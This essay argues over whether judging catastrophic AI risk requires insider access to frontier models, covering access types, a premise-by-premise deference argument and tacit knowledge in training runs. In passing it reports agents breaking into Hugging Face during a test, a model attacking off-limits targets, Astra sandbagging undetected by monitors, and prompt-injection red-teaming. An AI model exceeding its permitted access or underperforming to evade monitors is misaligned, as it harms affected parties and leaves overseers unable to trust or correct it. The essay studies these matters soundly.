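# The Argument That Assessing Catastrophic AI Risk Requires Frontier Model Access

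## How frontier models are made, and who can see what

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, released or not. A handful of companies train such models and hold most of the evidence about how the models behave. Some people conclude that only these companies can judge how likely a frontier model is to cause a catastrophe, so everyone else, including the governments of countries without a leading AI company, should defer to them. Catastrophe here means mass death, lasting loss of human control over AI, or damage to society on a similar scale. Deferring means adopting someone's judgment because it is theirs, without being able to check the reasons.

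Here, an insider is someone who works for a company that trains frontier models and can see its models and internal data. An outsider is anyone else, such as an academic, an independent evaluator, or a government official in any country. How much more insiders know depends on what evidence is produced when a model is made and who can see it.

### From pretraining to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, is a convenient example because the company published a good deal about the model's last months of development.

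Astra, like other language models, began as a predictor of text. In pretraining, a developer feeds a neural network an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next fragment well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most later methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A company can watch the loss fall during a run and compare it across generations of models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Labs rarely share such data, as Kaplan concedes, though OpenAI and Anthropic both published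 loss curves in late 2026.

A training run also produces checkpoints, saved copies of the model at successive stages. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened control over who could open them. Outsiders have less information about the training data. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, which mentions diverse datasets and a filter that, among other things, reduces personal information.

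Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned high scores. OpenAI's models learn at this stage to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The evidence now includes scores on each kind of task, transcripts of the attempts, and the chains of thought, all of which staff can read as they are produced. Staff are also the first to know when something goes wrong. After OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) disclosed the restart four days later.

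Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which can change a model a great deal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Such scores are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch's own table lists GPT-4o at 129 and o3 at 147, which supports the same point. To show the range, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Anyone who can query a model can run benchmarks on it, so the public has scores for released models. Only the company has scores for an unreleased model, unless it lets someone else test it.

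Before release, the company also builds safeguards around the model. Astra's include trained refusals, classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Some outsiders saw this stage, including Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks that hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

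OpenAI's staff used Astra before the public did. The model first had to pass an alignment evaluation, then went through a period of restricted use before wider use as a coding agent. Monitors covered every session in which the model used tools, and they could page a person to stop the work. This stage produces a log of incidents, which bears directly on risk because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a model can do harm without ever reaching the public. Outsiders get a summary but not the logs behind it. OpenAI reports that in a simulation built on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

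At release, outsiders can use the model itself, though not always in its most capable form. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two configurations of one model. Anthropic offers Fable for general use, with extra safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It offers Mythos, with the relevant safeguards lifted, to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. The developer usually publishes a system card, its own account of its tests and the risks it found, at about the same time as the release. Once the model is in use, the company can see how its customers use it, while the public relies on what users, researchers and victims report.

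Insiders do not see everything either. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, they found it could deliberately underperform on a test without the monitors detecting this.

### The questions inside a risk assessment

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that safety standards tend to define risk by the probability and severity of a harm. Loss curves and benchmark scores do not measure either one, so an assessor has to estimate them by answering several narrower questions that require different kinds of evidence.

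| Question | Example of evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and built a working attack from them | The model |
| What does it tend to do? | GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted off-limits targets in 55.4% of runs on very hard tasks; Astra never did | The model |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to get past its refusals; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | The model and the company around it |
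| Who might misuse it? | The number, skill and motives of criminal groups and hostile states | The world |
| How exposed is society? | How fast hospitals, banks and power companies repair known flaws | The world |

The figures for Astra come from OpenAI. The test with planted targets used only two kinds of target, in unusually difficult hacking exercises, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero on it does not show that the model would respect every boundary in other settings.

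Facts about a model can't always be separated cleanly from facts about the world. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. A model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, so whether it qualifies can depend partly on how secure those systems are. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do also depends on prompting, its tools and the other software it connects to. The distinction is still useful, because someone who spends a year on a training team will learn a great deal about what Astra can do but nothing in particular about how many hospitals run unpatched software.

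How much each question matters depends on the route to harm. OpenAI treats malicious use and unauthorised action by the model as separate pathways. In malicious use, the model's tendencies matter mainly because they affect how readily it refuses. Unauthorised action needs no attacker, so the model's tendencies are central to that pathway.

Companies eventually combine the answers into an overall judgment of risk. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment failures from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Outsiders can read that judgment, but they need access to check it.

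### Four kinds of access

Access means what an assessor may see or do. The usual terms for it come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted them to AI and added a category for evidence outside the model.

With black-box access, an assessor can send the model inputs and study the outputs. For example, the assessor might give the model a hundred hacking problems and count how many it solves. Black-box access can go well beyond what a customer gets. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) include access to checkpoints, unfiltered chains of thought, and "helpful-only" versions not trained to refuse harmful requests.

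Grey-box access lets an evaluator see some of a model's internal information, often the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. With these, the evaluator can estimate directly how likely a given answer is, whereas a black-box tester would have to sample repeatedly and might still miss a rare answer.

White-box access lets an assessor examine a model's weights and activations (the internal signals as the model processes an input) and retrain the model at will. Anthropic used this kind of evidence in assessing Claude Sonnet 5, whose internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. That is a reason for caution about the model's test results that its answers alone might not reveal. White-box access doesn't require the company to hand over the weights, since an assessor can run analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy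 anything.

Outside-the-box access covers documents, data and staff. Brundage and colleagues list examples ranging from training documentation, system logs and computing records to board minutes, formal interviews and casual conversations with employees. Such access can be narrow. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, so they lacked even black-box access to it, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

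Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues class all retraining as white-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. An earlier paper, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), lists what a researcher can do instead of using colour labels: sample from a model, fine-tune it, inspect it, modify it, or study its training data and snapshots. Bucknall and Trager interviewed researchers and found that sampling was enough for many evaluations of the time, but that missing information about a model often limited what anyone could conclude.

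Deeper access does not always give a better answer. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to detect lies told by four openly available language models, and varied how much of each model's interior the detectors could see. The gain came from access to one hidden layer. More access did not reliably help with types of lie that were absent from the detectors' training. In a separate test of fairness, extra queries and a larger detector helped more than deeper access. These were small experiments on models well short of the frontier, so they are weak evidence of how much access a catastrophic risk assessment needs, but they suggest that the amount depends on the question being assessed.

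### Who does the assessing

Frontier companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do much of the testing of their own models. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own and examines companies' claims about risk. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss figures, was published two days after OpenAI released them. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests frontier models, sometimes before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, does similar work for the American government. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the two government bodies has found safety problems that developers then fixed before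 release.

### Judging from abroad

Every model that set a record on the Epoch AI index between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, all of which are American or American-owned. China is close behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, which the record had passed by early March. France's Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 143 in April 2026, roughly the record in December 2024. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. By that standard, China has frontier developers but France, judging by these scores, does not.

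For most governments, frontier models are the products of foreign companies operating under foreign law. Their officials can query the released version and read the system card, but otherwise they depend on what the company or its host government chooses to tell them. Their countries are still exposed to the danger, since an attack on a widely used browser works wherever people run that browser.

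The European Union has tried to narrow the gap through its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it agree to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, with at least 20 business days for most evaluations. In practice, access has fallen short of this. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

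Brundage and colleagues think competing governments are unlikely to let each other look deeply into their AI systems, and they propose independent auditors as go-betweens. They acknowledge that states have accepted mutual inspection before, even of missile facilities, but prefer not to count on it.

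## The argument, premise by premise

Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, but several more steps separate that fact from a duty to defer. In its strongest form, the argument runs as follows:

1. A sound assessment of the catastrophic risk from a frontier model requires certain evidence, such as internal test results and incident logs, and certain skills, such as drawing out everything a model can do.
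2. Insiders have the evidence and the skills, and can use them to reach a sound assessment.
3. Outsiders lack them and cannot acquire them soon enough to matter.
4. People who cannot assess a risk soundly should defer to people who can.
5. Outsiders should therefore defer to insiders about catastrophic risk.
6. A state with frontier companies can draw on insiders' judgment, while a state without them has only outsiders to consult.
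7. States without frontier companies should therefore defer to states that have them.

Steps 2, 3 and 6 are empirical claims about what insiders know, what outsiders lack and what governments find out. Step 4 is normative, since it concerns what people should do about a difference in knowledge. Step 1 is mostly empirical, but calling an assessment "sound" involves a value judgment, because how accurate it has to be depends on the decision at hand and on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Steps 5 and 7 are conclusions.

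The second half of step 2, that insiders can assess the risk soundly, is easy to accept without noticing. Insiders have no special knowledge of how exposed society is, and even their knowledge of their own models is incomplete, as Astra's undetected underperformance showed. If insiders can't assess the risk soundly either, outsiders have reason to distrust everybody's estimates and no particular reason to adopt the company's. Step 4 also assumes that insiders report what they believe, an assumption that theories of expertise and trust address.

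Step 6 needs more support than it usually gets. American officials are outsiders too, and do not learn what OpenAI knows just because it is an American company. The host government has to obtain the companies' evidence and then describe it honestly to other countries, so a foreign government that defers is trusting both the companies and Washington. Fortune (2026) reported in April, after Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed financial policymakers, that many countries were wary of relying on American technology because the US government had shown it would exploit supply-chain bottlenecks for other ends. States also have alternatives to deferring to one another. Nichols (2026) reports that in October Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural-network methods behind current AI, joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches.

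### Who has asserted which parts

None of the people quoted below asserts all seven steps. Most of them assert something close to step 1, often about a different activity.

Anthropic, in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), argued that safety research has to use frontier models, and called this a major reason for the company's existence. It gave four reasons. The most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, such as Debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. Researchers need to see how safety methods behave as models grow. And if future models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will need compelling evidence of the danger, which Anthropic expected researchers could get only by using large models.

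The first three reasons concern doing research. A chemist may need a particular laboratory to discover that a compound is toxic, but other people can judge the results without it. The fourth reason is closer to a claim about assessing danger, but Anthropic wanted the evidence in order to persuade others. In its most pessimistic scenario, the company's job would be to raise the alarm so that the world's institutions could act. People persuaded by evidence have checked the reasons themselves, so they are not deferring. Anthropic also said it planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety, which would make little sense if outsiders could not do the work.

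Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, made the same point about research the following year in *The Checklist* (Bowman, 2024). He wrote that the company's ability to do safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. If it ran short of computing power or botched a pretraining run, it could lose most of its chance to contribute, so he considered staying near the frontier perhaps its top priority, subject to safety constraints. Bowman was giving a personal view and expected most colleagues to disagree with some of it.

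Much of the rest of the essay is hard to reconcile with deference. Bowman wants tests clear enough to convince third parties that a model needs stronger protection, and public evidence that Anthropic has met its own standards. Bowman also proposes the LeCun Test, a thought experiment named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which another developer adopts Anthropic's safety policy as binding but puts someone in charge who thinks the worries behind it are mostly nonsense. If the policy is well written, observers should still expect the developer to behave safely, or at least to fail visibly. A policy that passes would protect people without requiring them to trust the judgment of whoever runs it. Bowman also says Anthropic lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to act alone on AI's wider effects on society, such as those on jobs.

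Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, could see what was coming. Although this resembles steps 2 and 3 combined, Aschenbrenner credits these people with trusting trendlines, mainly growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms, each at about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year. People outside the labs can estimate both. Aschenbrenner also says that the essay draws only on public information, personal ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Gossip is a kind of access that people elsewhere, such as an official in Nairobi, don't have, but an essay written from these sources is weak evidence that judging the danger requires a company's internal data. Aschenbrenner leaves open whether the few hundred will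 be right about the next few years.

The nearest thing to the full argument came from a commenter on Anthropic's 2023 LessWrong post, who suspected that nobody could tell whether working on frontier models was necessary without doing that work. The commenter felt that if anyone could judge the bet, it would be Anthropic's own teams, which seemed "kind of dangerous". The commenter accepted something like steps 1 to 3 and then asked for independent oversight and stronger internal criticism. Jack Clark, who ran Anthropic's policy team, wrote in the same discussion that the company was well placed to inform policymakers, who would probably give more weight to labs that had helped them early on. He was describing influence more than deference. He also backed a publicly funded American research resource so that more people could analyse large models.

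Several insiders made the factual claims more forcefully in 2026 and drew conclusions opposite to step 5. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, written after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, say that people in their position see risks before anyone else, and then ask OpenAI to embed outside auditors. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, calls the frontier invisible to everyone outside the companies and asks for disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Pachocki and Kaplan, asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted governments to be able to act, which suggests they don't think governments should simply take their word.

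Insiders also differ in their public assessments of the risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Benton reports that one senior researcher, Evan Hubinger, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Anthropic officially rated the risk from alignment failures in its latest models as "low". These judgments don't contradict each other, since Hubinger's covers AI in general and Anthropic's covers particular models. But an official who had decided to defer to insiders would still have to choose whose judgment to adopt, and on which question.

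### Three meanings of "requires"

Step 1 is that sound assessment *requires* inside evidence and skills. This could mean that outsiders can't assess the risk at all, can't assess it precisely, or can't assess it in time. Each version has different consequences for deference.

The claim that no assessment at all is possible without frontier model access is false in general, though it is true of dangers that outsiders don't know exist. Benton warns, for example, that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. But in September 2026 Bengio wrote *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* to explain that year's agent incidents from outside the companies, using published accounts by OpenAI, METR and others. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risk. In an interview with the news site Transformer, *The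 ball is in policymakers' hands* (2026), Bengio said that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year. Frontier models had since shown early signs of deception and cheating. Researchers had identified these concerns before they had a model that behaved that way, but they needed the model, and for the agent incidents the companies' disclosures, to find out whether the concerns were justified.

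*No precise assessment.* Fortune reported that in April 2026, European regulators and executives said they had not gained access to Mythos or could not fully gauge the scale of the vulnerabilities it had found. Policymakers still knew enough to warn that such systems might expose weaknesses across the world's banks.

Whether a rough assessment is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government would delay any release that carried more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. If outsiders can say only that the chance lies between 1 in 200 and 1 in 20, they already know enough to call for a delay. If their range runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the chance could be above or below the threshold, and the company's evidence could settle which. The government could then accept the company's figure, demand the evidence behind it, or hold the release until the range narrows. The wide range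 makes the evidence valuable, but it isn't a reason to accept the company's figure rather than take one of the other two options.

*No timely assessment.* Outsiders may be able to judge a model well, but only once it is public, and by then the company has a better one. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to calculate that Anthropic's best internal model led its best public one by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index between late February and late September 2026. The record on Epoch's own index rose 36 points in the 39 months between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, so 5 points is a little over five months of progress. This conversion is rough because the two scales may not match exactly.

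A lag of that length matters a lot if the danger comes from the internal model. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believe it would be safe to release their strongest internal models. Almost nobody else could examine those models. But a lag supports deferring to the company only until outsiders get the model. They can then compare it with what the company said and decide how far to trust the next assurance.

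The weaker versions of step 1 are much easier to defend than the strongest, but they support a weaker conclusion. Outsiders may still have something to contribute even if their assessments are imprecise or some months late.

### The transfer test

Step 3 says that outsiders *cannot* soon get what insiders have. Sometimes they cannot, and sometimes the company has simply not given it to them. To tell these apart, one can ask of any advantage whether it would vanish if the company gave a competent outsider the model, the data or time with its staff. There are three possible outcomes:

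- The advantage ends with disclosure. The outsider reads the document or runs the model and is then as well placed as the insider.
- The advantage ends only with time spent alongside practitioners. The outsider has the files but has to watch people work, and question them, before the files make sense.
- The advantage persists. Only someone who has done the job for years can make the judgment, and no amount of sharing replaces that.

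If a company discovers a better way to train its models and keeps it secret, insiders can foresee more capable models than outsiders expect. Bowman points out that such findings often fit in a few sentences or paragraphs, and that departing staff will naturally remember them. A competent outsider could therefore learn the essentials in an afternoon, so insiders lose their advantage once the discovery is disclosed. Bowman thinks companies should guard these secrets closely, and there may be good reasons for that. The test only shows whether knowledge can be passed on, so it doesn't settle whether sharing it would be wise.

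If disclosure would end an advantage, step 3 is true only because a company has chosen not to disclose. The company can argue that the benefits of secrecy outweigh the harms, but it can't treat outsiders' ignorance as unavoidable. If outsiders need time with practitioners, the obvious remedy is to place evaluators inside the company. According to Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The argument for deference is strongest when the advantage persists.

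The test assumes that competent outsiders exist. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs are drawing professors and students away from universities, and that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. If that went far enough, a company could disclose its files and no outsider would be able to assess them. For now, people move in both directions. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Of the three people OpenAI fired, Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. Because people change employers, neither the labs nor outsiders hold these skills permanently, but this doesn't help a government that can't attract such people.

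Outsiders could also gain hands-on experience by building their own frontier models. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski (2026) takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. He proposes a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies. This would give more people first-hand knowledge, but it would also increase the number of organisations building potentially dangerous systems.

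### Building the danger in order to study it

Critics objected to Anthropic from the start that if a company can learn whether a powerful model is dangerous only by having one, somebody has to create the danger first. Anthropic justified its work partly by saying that larger models differ from smaller ones in sudden and unpredictable ways. A commenter on Anthropic's post cited an example from an Anthropic paper, in which models could barely do three-digit addition until, after a slight increase in size, they got 80% of the problems right. The commenter argued that a developer who expects such surprises should stop and work out how they arise before training anything bigger. Other commenters feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding each other up.

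Anthropic had anticipated the objection and called it a "difficult trade-off". It accepted that safety research must not hasten the deployment of dangerous technology, but argued that vital research would slow dramatically if the most cautious researchers worked only on models far behind the frontier. It planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. It had also trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for research before offering it to the public. In the forum discussion, its staff added that the abrupt changes they had seen usually unfolded over roughly tenfold increases in computing power, which would allow some warning, though they did not claim to know that this pattern would continue.

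This is a reasonable defence of having some safety researchers at the frontier, but it gives much weaker support for deferring to developers' judgments of risk. Once a model exists, someone other than its builder can assess it, so the need for somebody to build frontier models doesn't show that the builders should judge them.

Another comment in that discussion raises the worry that the groups building AI may be biased towards optimism. Suppose many groups estimate how dangerous it would be to build a powerful model, and their estimates differ partly by chance. The groups that underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead. They then become the insiders, with more evidence than anyone else but a starting bias towards thinking the project acceptable. Not all insiders are optimistic, as Hubinger and Benton show. But even people who consider AI very dangerous could be biased in a subtler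 way, by overestimating how much good they do by building it carefully.

### Bengio's appeal to leave

Bengio (2026) describes a similar bias in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter published on October 8, 2026. He admits that for years he fell for motivated reasoning and believed whatever let him keep doing research he enjoyed. He argues that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also argues that shareholders, profit and fear of rivals constrain the chief executives.

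None of this refutes the claim that insiders know more. Bengio concedes it, listing access to "vastly more information and resources" among the real reasons to stay. The letter is about how people should use their careers, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that only insiders can measure the danger.

One remark does bear on step 1. Bengio says AI researchers predicted, years or even decades ahead, most of the harms now appearing. If so, outsiders can make some assessment without access. But he doesn't say how many predictions failed, and foreseeing a type of harm is much easier than estimating its probability or date. His remark counters the claim that outsiders can make no assessment at all, but it doesn't address the claims about precision and timing.

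Bengio's alternative goes a little further. LawZero, the non-profit Bengio founded in Montreal, is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Bengio's research group has also used leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for safety work, as Bengio explained in the talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. With money, models and former lab staff, people outside the companies could build up many of the skills they lack according to step 3. They still would not have access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models. Staff who left those companies would lose access too, and their knowledge would go out of date with the next training run.

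## Tacit knowledge of training runs

The people who run a large training job make many decisions that no paper fully explains, such as whether a sudden rise in the loss is harmless, which text to train on and in what proportions, how far to trust a forecast based on small models, and whether a surprising test score reflects a change in the model or a mistake in the test. They learn to make these decisions partly through practice and partly from colleagues. Sociologists call such knowledge tacit if people have not written it down, or cannot fully do so. If judging a model's danger depends on tacit knowledge, outsiders might be unable to judge it even with every file the company has.

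### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists rely on tacit knowledge. Riding a bicycle is a common example, since most riders cannot say how they keep their balance. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how such knowledge passes, or fails to pass, between laboratories. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of a property of sapphire crystals that Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat. Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached the Western laboratories.

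Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because someone is keeping a secret, following a habit, or unaware that a listener needs to be told, and any of these could change. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of Collins's book on the subject, that Collins locates it in society, not in any individual. A newcomer acquires it by joining in, much as children learn what counts as rude.

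By the transfer test, disclosure ends an advantage only if the advantage is relational. Bodily skill hardly matters in training a language model, which mostly involves writing code and reading graphs. The deference argument therefore depends on how much of a training team's know-how is relational and how much is collective.

### Copying a laser

Collins's best-known case is the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in 1970, after keeping it secret for two years. The device was small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and at five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources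 alone, even when those included unpublished reports. The laboratories learned through visits, phone calls and exchanges of staff. Four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved someone working temporarily at another laboratory.

Laboratories kept some of the missing knowledge secret. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always proves you have done something but never lets anyone else do it. Competing laboratories let visitors look round and answered their questions, but volunteered little. In other cases the builders did not realise they had the knowledge. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explained that the wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short. People who had visited a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. People working from a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench,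 which made the wire too long for the laser to work.

The length of the wire is relational knowledge because someone could have passed it on in one sentence once they realised that it mattered. Builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which the team it was helping could not manage. Two other teams built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape and the other with electrodes made from aluminium banister rail.

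Collins acknowledged that a new experimental technique suited his argument unusually well. Outsiders also have an advantage with training runs that they didn't have with lasers, because training code has to specify what the computer does at every step, whereas a circuit diagram can leave out the length of a wire. A full release of code and data therefore includes many details of the kind that the laser builders left out, although it may not explain why anyone chose them.

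### What open training records contain

Meta published an early record of this kind. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes training a model with 175 billion parameters that was meant to match OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta also released the engineers' day-to-day logbook so that other researchers could build on the work, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). Lockwood reports in *OPT-175B* that the logbook is 114 pages long and calculates that the training job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

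Hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts in two months. The loss also diverged several times, climbing without coming back down. The engineers found they could recover by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They noticed that divergences tended to coincide with the collapse of a scaling factor used in the model's low-precision arithmetic and a surge in the signals in its final layer. They therefore looked for a checkpoint at which the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the signals would shrink, and they managed to put this practical know-how into a sentence or two.

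OPT is now old, and small by current standards. Marin, a newer open project, publishes its code, data and experiments as it goes. In 2025 it trained a 32-billion-parameter model and wrote a retrospective that includes its mistakes.

**Loss spikes.** Marin's loss jumped repeatedly during the first 70,000 steps, far more often than in its earlier model with 8 billion parameters. The team asked other practitioners about the spikes. Some said the run was doomed, some hedged and some thought the spikes looked acceptable. The loss recovered quickly, which reassured the team, and a report Marin wrote at the time added that the model was well ahead of its other test models for the computing power used. The team limited the size of updates and skipped suspicious ones, which made the spikes milder but didn't remove them. At 80,000 steps the spikes became unavoidable. Rebuilding the records kept by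 the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) delayed the problem by a few thousand steps, and switching to a different optimiser also failed.

Marin eliminated the spikes by adding QK-Norm, a change to the model's architecture that rescales some of the signals it uses to relate one word to another. Other teams, including one at Google DeepMind, had already reported that QK-Norm helped. Marin had considered using it from the start but decided against it because its 8-billion-parameter model and a trial at 70 billion had been stable without it. The retrospective calls that decision hubris. The team's hands-on experience misled it, even though the answer was in published reports. Marin notes that Meta seems to have trained much larger models without QK-Norm, perhaps through better tuning, so Meta may have known something that it did not publish.

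Practitioners disagree about how much anyone understands loss spikes. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a practical guide, says that people develop an intuition by studying many loss curves, but that their explanations are often educated guesses. Other teams have replaced some of this intuition with procedures. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a model with about 300 billion parameters, describes a system that skips the affected update, saves the data, tries again, and automatically lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on a biology model, compared checkpoints from before and after each large spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. An outsider with the checkpoints could run the same comparison.

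Research can also correct the procedures. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping the batches of text that trigger fast spikes delays the next failure by only a few steps, because the underlying instability remains. It also traces the cause of a slower kind of spike that appears only after prolonged training and ends the run. A team that had never trained a model for that long could not have learned about the slower kind from experience.

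**Data mixtures.** Marin lists every source in its training data with its share, down to the 2.27% that came from a collection of computer code. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a set of course slides, teaches engineers to draw every batch from a fixed mixture, because a model trained on one source after another tends to forget the earlier ones. The reasons one mixture works better than another are harder to write down. Zhang and colleagues dropped parts of a text collection called the Pile partly because those parts caused instability in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which a list of percentages would not show.

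Even a complete recipe can contain a fault its writers have not noticed. Late in Marin's run, the training loss shifted abruptly while the loss on held-out text stayed steady. The team inferred that the model was fine and the data had changed, although nobody had changed the mixture. The likely cause was the shuffling method, which could place similar documents close together, and a better shuffle removed the problem.

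Companies train small models to predict how a large one will turn out. A standard formula for the loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, and E, A, B, α and β are constants to be estimated. Many studies give every test model the same amount of text per parameter, so that D = kN. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. The two exponents usually come out nearly equal, and if α = β the formula reduces to L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α, so the test runs determine only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. The forecast can then go wrong if the large run uses a different ratio of text to parameters. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) adds that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow once a forecast goes beyond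 the computing power already tested.

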